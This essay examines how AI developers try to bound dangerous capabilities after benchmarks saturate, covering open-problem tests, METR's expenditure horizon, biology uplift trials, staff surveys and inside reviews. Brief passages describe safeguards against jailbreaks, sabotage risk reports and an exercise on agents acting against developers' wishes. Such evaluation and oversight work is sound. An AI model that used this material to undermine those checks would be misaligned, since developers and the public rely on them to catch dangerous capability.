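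The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The top score is therefore 3%, which leaves the benchmark almost all its headroom.

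Even so, Astra could do better than 3%. Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and the model solved three more problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) conclude in *FrontierMath Erdős* that "spending more finds more". Astra solved two of the three problems in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt would usually have missed them. It also failed in 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

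The headroom shrank within two months. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Astra had not solved 12 of those 17 in the attempts reported in September. TNW reported that the proofs came from a model OpenAI had not released, so the September results still hold for Astra, but they gave little indication of what OpenAI's next model could do.

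For safety, the main difficulty with using unsolved problems as tests is that they are too hard. A model that fails a problem no human has solved may still be more capable than nearly every human expert. It could be far from able to settle an Erdős conjecture and still be able to guide a novice through making a known virus, which trained biologists can already do.

A bound this high could matter for a danger that requires better work than people have ever done, if the danger depends on the ability being tested. A model wouldn't need to settle conjectures about prime numbers to replace an AI company's entire research staff, because those researchers don't settle them either.

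Some of the failures may not reflect mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model resolved another famous Erdős problem, the proof was 18 pages long in ordinary language, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to derive a known result that Lean's library did not contain. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money writing it in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. Some conjectures may also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case every model will fail them. In an older Epoch AI set of open problems, an estimated 10 to 40% had no solution of the required form.

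Each problem can also test for discovery only once, because later models may learn the published solution in training. Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends, and excluding all 17 solved problems would leave 51. The first problems solved are probably the easiest, so the remaining ones will be even further above the level that matters for most dangers.

### Problems with unpublished answers

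First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have already solved in their own research but not published. Each problem has a known solution, and the contributor can say how long it took to find. A failure on one of these problems is more useful for setting an upper bound, because the model has failed at something a particular kind of expert can do.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. In late April, the contributors tried the problems on several models, including versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none. About a month later, the organisers gave GPT-5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses built on public models up to 24 hours each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of these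 four systems produced a proof that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system got six or seven basically right.

In April, fairly recent models had failed all ten problems, which were of known difficulty and free of contamination. If testing had stopped then, this would have looked like good evidence of a limit. Within five weeks, systems with more time, a stronger model and better harnesses had solved all but three. Those three are better evidence of a limit, particularly one in metric geometry on which no system made substantial progress. On each of the other two, at least one system found an approach that might work after major repairs.

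Three failures are not many, and they took a lot of work to obtain. The organisers recruited 30 expert referees, and two or three of them read each solution. They had to read closely, because the AI systems tended to write out the routine steps in detail and gloss over the hardest ones. The United Nations University noted that the ten questions in the project's first batch were too few for statistical reliability, and that making them public prevents their reuse. The organisers planned a third batch for August to October 2026.

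First Proof's design might suit dangerous fields better than open problems do. A virologist or a security researcher could supply an unpublished problem and describe the training someone would need to solve it. But First Proof publishes all its problems, solutions and logs, which would be dangerous if they included instructions for a weapon.

### A contest with no top score

A contest to make an engine more efficient has no maximum score, because an engine can always be improved a little. But the tester still needs to know what score would be dangerous. In July, METR (2026) proposed an answer for AI research called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

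The two can cross because agents tend to find easy improvements quickly and then run out, while people keep finding harder ones. METR compares this to picking apples, where a picker who can reach only the low branches won't double the harvest by going out a second time.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record. It estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

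METR then gave six models the record-holding program from March 2026 and let each spend about $10,000 on computing and on running the model. At METR's rate, a person would have gained about 4% for that money. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it vanished when METR timed their programs again. The horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300, and they depended heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

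| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the human cost because it couldn't fully count the reading and conversation behind people's ideas. If so, the true horizons are longer than its main estimates, and a developer that used those estimates as a ceiling would be too optimistic. The size of the speed-up is more certain. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives about 1.3% for Opus 4.8 in the middle row and 1.4% in the bottom row, so under either assumption the model had nearly stopped improving the program.

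This measure comes closer than the others to producing failures near a danger threshold. As long as an agent stops making progress before people do, the two curves cross and the horizon exists. Once agents keep up at any budget, the curves no longer cross. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research under many developers' policies. Testers can therefore measure the agent falling short until about the point where the developer needs to act.

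So far, however, METR has measured it on one small problem. Developers may have trained their models on that problem, and much of real AI research has no single number to improve. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments taking 70 to 90% of most budgets. METR expects that a better setup would cut the cost without raising the maximum speed-up much, but it has not tested this.

The experiment also tested only agents working alone. A developer whose threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress needs to know how much researchers achieve with AI help, and an agent that soon runs out of ideas could still save them a lot of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which were the models whose limits were then in question.

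### A few long jobs

Kapoor's team wants to supplement benchmarks with close study of a few practical jobs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that testers need many attempts only when they are measuring average performance. To find out the most an agent can do, they can choose one or two long, realistic jobs, spend freely on them, remove irrelevant obstacles and read the full record of what happened.

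Such jobs can be expensive. Building a C compiler with Claude agents cost about $20,000. The team's iPhone app cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on developing it. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had approved the app.

The paper acknowledges statistical drawbacks. Other researchers may be unable to reproduce a run, and chance differences between runs can be larger than the differences between models. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did on its own. The internet also changes, so the same job is a different test a year later.

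The small samples severely limit how low an upper bound can be set. By the formula for runs of failures, a single failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 95%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $300,000 at the price of the app and $6 million at the price of the compiler.

A closely studied failure can still be more informative than a zero in a table. If people have already removed obstacles such as login pages and lost passwords, whatever stops the agent is more likely to be a real weakness. The record may show, for example, that the agent never understood the problem, or that it was one command from finishing. But readers can miss things in a record of hundreds of millions of tokens, and deciding which obstacles are irrelevant takes expert judgement. The method is much better suited to its main purpose, giving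 early warning of what agents will soon do routinely.

Long jobs also give a model time to learn. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that testing before release can't bound a model's abilities if the model improves with practice afterwards. Epoch AI checks for such improvement by having models play a long, complicated board game repeatedly. So far the models have shown little or none.

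### Running an old test many times

Running an existing test many times can produce a better bound, as long as models still fail part of it. In 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on its FrontierMath benchmark 32 times and concluded that 100 more attempts would not reveal many more problems that the model could solve. It then pooled these runs with about 90 others, from several models and harnesses, and estimated that the models of the day could together solve fewer than 70% of the problems.

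This is a more careful ceiling than a single score because it allows for luck and some variation in the harness. But it applied to the models of 2025, and newer ones have since passed it. A developer could use the same method on its own model shortly before release if it had a suitable dangerous task that the model still failed, but more runs can't set a ceiling once the model passes every task.

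### Reading how models succeed

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a study from October 2026, tested whether the working of AI models that get full marks on a test can help predict which would do better on a harder one. A teacher could make the same kind of guess about two students with full marks if one wrote short, confident solutions and the other crossed out pages of work first.

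The researchers simulated saturation with past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped models by the half-year they were released in and used each group as a reference for predicting the next. A question counted as saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. The researchers used item response theory to measure each model's true ability on the remaining, harder questions.

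The methods used only transcripts of saturated questions that a model had answered correctly. In the most successful method, an AI judge compared two models' transcripts at a time and decided which suggested more ability. Across 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, this reduced the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, or 5.3-fold. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the answers, did not clearly beat the baseline.

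The improvement is real but smaller than the 5.3-fold reduction in squared error suggests, because squaring exaggerates large errors. Taking square roots gives a reduction of about 2.3-fold, from a typical error of 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it assumed that every new model was as good as the average model of the previous half-year. A baseline that assumed the usual progress might have been more accurate. When the researchers looked at each field separately, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

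The method failed worst on a new kind of model, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They made up five of the eight targets in a further test on models from early 2025. The judge had only older models for reference, and its estimates of the reasoning models' mathematical ability were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On the simplest version of the ability scale, if the judge's estimate implied that a model had a 10% chance of solving a problem, the model's actual chance would be 48 to 69%.

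This error is in the unsafe direction for an upper bound, and it occurred when a developer most needs a warning. Comparisons with older models are least reliable when a new technique makes models suddenly better. Ordinary progress caused less trouble, since the judge's errors did not grow as target models moved further ahead of the best reference model.

When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the squared error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. This matters because developers can read their own models' reasoning, but outside testers often can't. With the reasoning hidden, the judge still beat the baseline in coding on all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

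The method also needs some unsaturated questions. The researchers knew how good the reference models were because those models had attempted harder problems and failed some of them. A developer with no such problems left can't calibrate the judge. Reading transcripts could extend a test's useful life by a model generation or so, but it can't replace the harder test. The method also predicts general skill in a field without showing that the model fails at the dangerous task.

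### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets more out of old tests by combining them. Epoch AI describes a version that covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Each model gets one number for its capability, like a chess rating. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty and another for its slope, which determines how quickly scores climb from near zero to near perfect as models improve.

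Models that have taken more than one benchmark link the benchmarks. If an old model and a middling one took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one took a hard test, the middling model's two scores show how the tests compare. Epoch AI can then compare the old model with the new one, even though they never took the same test. The calculation does this for all the benchmarks at once, and it takes little extra work because it uses existing scores.

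The index is good at showing trends. In simulated data, Epoch AI used it to reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But combining saturated tests doesn't reveal new failures, which is why Anthropic's own version gave such an uncertain estimate for Mythos Preview.

A precise index still couldn't set a bound on a particular danger, because it averages different abilities. A model that scores 60 for hacking and 60 for biology has the same average as one that scores 80 for hacking and 40 for biology. If hacking becomes dangerous at 70, only the second model has passed that threshold, and you couldn't tell from the average.

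Real models are less lopsided than this, since their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI isn't sure why. A general ability may drive all the scores, somewhat like IQ. Or AI companies may work on every field separately for each release, for example by buying training data for each field. In that case, a company that put most of its effort into hacking could produce a very dangerous model whose score on a general index had hardly risen.

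A low index is still some evidence that a model is weak at hacking, because models with a low index have usually scored poorly on hacking too. METR relied partly on such general comparisons when its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. But an upper bound depends more on the size of the exceptions than on the usual pattern, and a developer can find out whether its model is an exception only by giving it hacking tasks.

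## Can trials, expert judgement or inside access replace benchmarks?

When a model scores too high on tests for its developer to rule out a danger, the developer can look for other evidence. It can run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. It can also ask experts, including its own staff, what the model can do, let outsiders examine its internal data, or study how often the model succeeds in everyday work. To replace these tests, the evidence must be available before the developer decides whether to release the model, come from people who don't benefit from a particular result, and set an upper limit on what the model could help someone do.

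### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they tried to make was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. They were told what to achieve but not how, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included useless ones.

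The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access only to the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show that AI made participants worse. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from a cut of about three quarters to a rise from 6.6% to about 17%.

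The trial was too small for a task this hard. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. An 80% chance would have required about 630 people, by the usual sample-size formula. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI did not double the odds.

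Other results suggest that AI did help somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each step but one. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

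Hong and colleagues conclude from that interval that average effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely. A saturated benchmark can't provide an upper limit like this, but a trial can, because people can still fail in the laboratory with help from a model that passes every written test.

The limit applies to the average novice, but a developer worried about weapons has to consider an unusually capable one. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Someone better at using AI might have benefited more, although participants who used it more heavily were no more successful at growing cells. The researchers warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They also did not test acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, where AI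 might or might not help.

The trial's upper limit described models that were no longer the strongest available when the results were published. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. For the first six weeks, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which were at least seven months old at publication. GPT-5 became available in the trial on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 when the paper appeared.

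Developers run quicker but less realistic trials. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Nobody had to carry out a plan, so the trial couldn't measure the practical obstacles that stopped most of the novices.

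Quick trials can also mislead when a developer compares one model with the next. In Anthropic's trial of virology protocols, people using Opus 4.6 had three days, while people using the older Opus 4.5 had four. The Opus 4.6 group made one more critical mistake on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that the shorter time might explain some of the difference. The result therefore may not mean that the newer model was less helpful.

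### When nobody wants to work without AI

METR's trials of programmers had a different problem. In the first, with data from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed tasks they needed to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, a Japanese article on the trial, reports that they still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

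That slowdown is now out of date, since it came from AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). In February 2026, however, METR (2026) announced that the data were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

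The main reason was that developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

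The missing people and tasks were probably the ones that AI would have helped most, so METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, which are of little use for setting an upper bound. Better models will make this problem worse because more developers will refuse to work without them, and a trial can't measure uplift if the experimenters can't fill the group that works without AI.

METR has considered running short, intensive experiments at higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Hong and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting the tasks themselves and blocking AI on the devices and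 network that the internet group used. This is easier with paid novices than with professionals who have deadlines.

### The survey of 16 researchers

Anthropic replaced its saturated tests of AI research with a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better tools and harnesses could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

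Anthropic then contacted the five who had given worrying answers. It had some reason to, because several had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either judged an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this inaccurate, because 15 people had put the chance below 50% but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

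The answer options were a bigger weakness. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, all 16 answers would still have looked reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

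The survey's wording may also have biased answers downward. Anthropic named the safety level in the title and told staff at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, but METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

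Choosing whom to ask is also hard. Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, who know most about what a model can do but whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time it chose a wider range of staff, some of whom may not have known how to get the most out of the model. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR doubted that people can judge such effects, because the developers in its first trial had badly misjudged theirs.

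Even a well-designed survey with sixteen confident answers about replacement would not have put an upper limit on how much AI could accelerate research, which is part of the danger. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing anyone, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) said it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The absence of such reports became evidence only after Anthropic released the model, so it could not have informed the release. METR published its review on 8 May, about three months after the release. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything.

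### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much greater access for its next assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, computing figures, staff surveys, counts of code written and spending on AI agents. It also conducted about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring this acceleration.

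In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval for that figure, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in the index's trend, while METR's range of 1.3 to 3 reflects its overall judgement.

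METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a great deal of uncertainty. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes more of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. METR's finding about training compute only partly addresses their analysis, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

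Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using the company's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. For example, a researcher who spends half the week waiting for experiments to finish can at most double their output, however fast they do everything else.

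The assessment shows why inside access is valuable. thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Without inside data, even these experts' estimates were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error when setting an upper bound.

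### Do Anthropic's own figures agree?

Anthropic had published lower figures shortly before. According to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in its later card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The 1.7 and METR's 1.9 are estimates of the same quantity. METR said its figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

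The comparison with the Opus 5.5 figure is less certain, because thezvi doesn't specify whether "at least 1.5" describes how much faster the index was rising or how much faster AI had made the research. If it describes the index, it matches the bottom of METR's interval, but if it describes AI's contribution, it should be compared with the factor of about 1.8, which METR's figures imply only roughly. Both readings are consistent with METR's results, because "at least 1.5" sets no upper limit.

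None of these figures measures AI progress in general. Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's, and Benjamin Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks. METR warned that Anthropic's index may exaggerate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that the company's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gave reasons its estimate might be too low, including the chance that further automation of research will speed up progress again.

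### What the public cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, so readers can't assume that the redacted parts would settle the matter.

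Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood in relation to its policy.

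McCandlish's argument has some force, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could itself accelerate AI research. But it will apply to almost any inside assessment of this question, because the evidence that would convince outsiders is the evidence that competitors want. Inside assessments of other questions need not have this problem. Earlier in the year, METR ran an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, a subject that may involve fewer trade secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

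METR is more independent of Anthropic than Anthropic's staff are, but it still depends on the company's cooperation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to models and let it use them for free. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive to share with METR.

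The assessment did not set an upper bound on capabilities, because it measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how capable they were. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. If anything, the findings count against an upper bound Anthropic had already set. In July, the company judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration caused by AI, but in November Cotra of METR thought, from reading the report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed it.

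### What the records of ordinary work show

Companies' records of their AI agents' work can also make AI look much weaker than benchmarks do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate the longest tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own figure because Naam allowed for failures that the agent did not cause, such as those due to vague instructions, impossible tasks and broken tools.

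Time horizons estimated from benchmarks are far longer than those in the companies' records. Forecasters have noticed that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts its time horizon on METR's tasks fairly well, with each extra five points roughly doubling the horizon. This method gives an 80% horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the one in its records, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long.

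Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might finish up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied at both companies, the gap would shrink from 33- or 41-fold to about three- to fourfold. That is still large, and Naam is right that it needs an explanation.

Records of code output suggest that AI is more useful than Naam's figures imply. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a personal note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher there. He assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his mathematics had been checked by Claude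 but not by a second person.

Kwa and Naam could both be right, because Naam measures what an agent reliably finishes on its own, while Kwa measures what people and agents produce together. An agent that completes only short tasks unaided could still save a researcher hours every day, if the researcher divides the work into small pieces and corrects its mistakes.

### Can an average limit the best case?

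A developer who used records like Naam's to set an upper bound on a model's capabilities would have to argue that a model which does poorly in ordinary work can't do something dangerous. But ordinary work is a poor guide to the most a model can do, just as a taxi's average speed in city traffic doesn't show how fast the car can go.

An average success rate limits how many tasks a model can be good at. By October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If each task has its own chance of success, the agents can succeed at least 90% of the time on at most 39% of those tasks (35 divided by 90), because a larger share would push the average above 35%. But OpenAI's success rates varied widely between types of work, and the average doesn't show which tasks the agents are good at. A developer that wanted to rule out cyberattacks would need to know that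 attacking software was not one of them.

Another problem is that the 80% standard suits an employer who wants to hand over a task without checking it, but an attacker who can retry may be satisfied with a much lower success rate. OpenAI's October figures imply a horizon of just over two hours at 50% success, compared with Naam's 16 minutes at 80%. The horizon would be longer still at 5%.

Ordinary users are also trying to get work done, not to find a model's limits, so records of their use give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve with the model.

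Averages are more informative about automated AI research, because a company's pace depends on the combined results of many ordinary tasks. If agents fail at most of those tasks and save little time on the rest, they can't currently be doubling the company's pace. To support that limit, the records would have to include the work people do with AI help and cover the company's strongest internal models. The limit would also need a short expiry date, since OpenAI's success rate on these longer tasks more than doubled between March and October.

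### Speed against independence

The earliest evidence tends to come from the developer. Anthropic had its survey in time for the release of Opus 4.6, whereas METR's review of it appeared three months later. Outsiders could work faster in some cases. The novices' laboratory work took eight weeks, and most of the remaining delay came between the end of the trial and publication. A developer that arranged such a trial on an unreleased model could learn the main result soon after the last session, although it would have to hold the model back for at least two months.

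A trial can also be only partly independent of AI developers. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance and kept the people judging the samples from knowing who had used AI. But one of their two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of major AI developers, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design.

| Evidence | Speed | Independence | Upper limit it can support |
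|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices | Eight weeks, then six months to publication | High, with some industry funding | Average help to novices from the models in the trial |
| Productivity trial with programmers | Months | High | None, once people avoid working without AI |
| Staff survey | Ready before release | Low | None, with the answers that Anthropic offered |
| Outside review with inside access | 11 weeks | Moderate, since the developer can redact | A rough range for the recent pace of progress, but not for what a model can do |
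| Records of ordinary work | Continuous | Low, since the developer decides what to publish | Average performance in that work, but not the best case |

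## What happens when a developer cannot show a ceiling?

If no test, trial, survey or outside review can set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, its developer still has to decide whether to release it. Some developers have applied the next level of safeguards as if the model were dangerous, and some have argued that their safeguards keep the risk low whatever the model can do. Anthropic has also rewritten the policy that required it to look for a limit.

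### Treating the threshold as reached

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the stricter protections of its ASL-3 standard without having concluded that the model needed them. Unlike with every earlier model, the company could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon.

Anthropic could do that because it had prepared. In October 2024, it had published a plan for these protections with four layers: checks on who gets access, AI classifiers that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones, slower monitoring for whatever the classifiers miss, and a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks after release.

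OpenAI made two similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. No earlier OpenAI model had launched with that cybersecurity rating.

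Precautions can be justified even if the model is probably not dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is over the threshold. Suppose also that releasing such a model without safeguards would do $100 million of harm, and that adequate safeguards cost $1 million. The expected harm is $5 million, so the safeguards are worth buying. But if no adequate safeguards exist, the only precaution left is to withhold the model. If that costs $20 million, a 5% chance doesn't justify it on this arithmetic. The developer would also bear that cost itself, while most of the harm from a release would fall on other people.

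Precaution becomes much harder once a developer runs out of safeguards to apply. In 2025 Painter said that a model able to automate AI research might require security against states, or arguments about its alignment and control that "might not be technically possible even today".

A developer that applies a precautionary rating must also still show that the model is below the next level. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, it had to show that the model didn't need ASL-4, and by February 2026 most of its automated biology tests for that level were saturated too. For AI research, Anthropic took a partial precaution. It maintained that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Such a report covers much of what would be in the safety case required above the threshold.

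On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the top level on its own scale, in GPT-6 Astra. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, so waiting for a firm answer before tightening controls could have left Astra without them. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the rollout two days later. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, including those from defenders outside the group.

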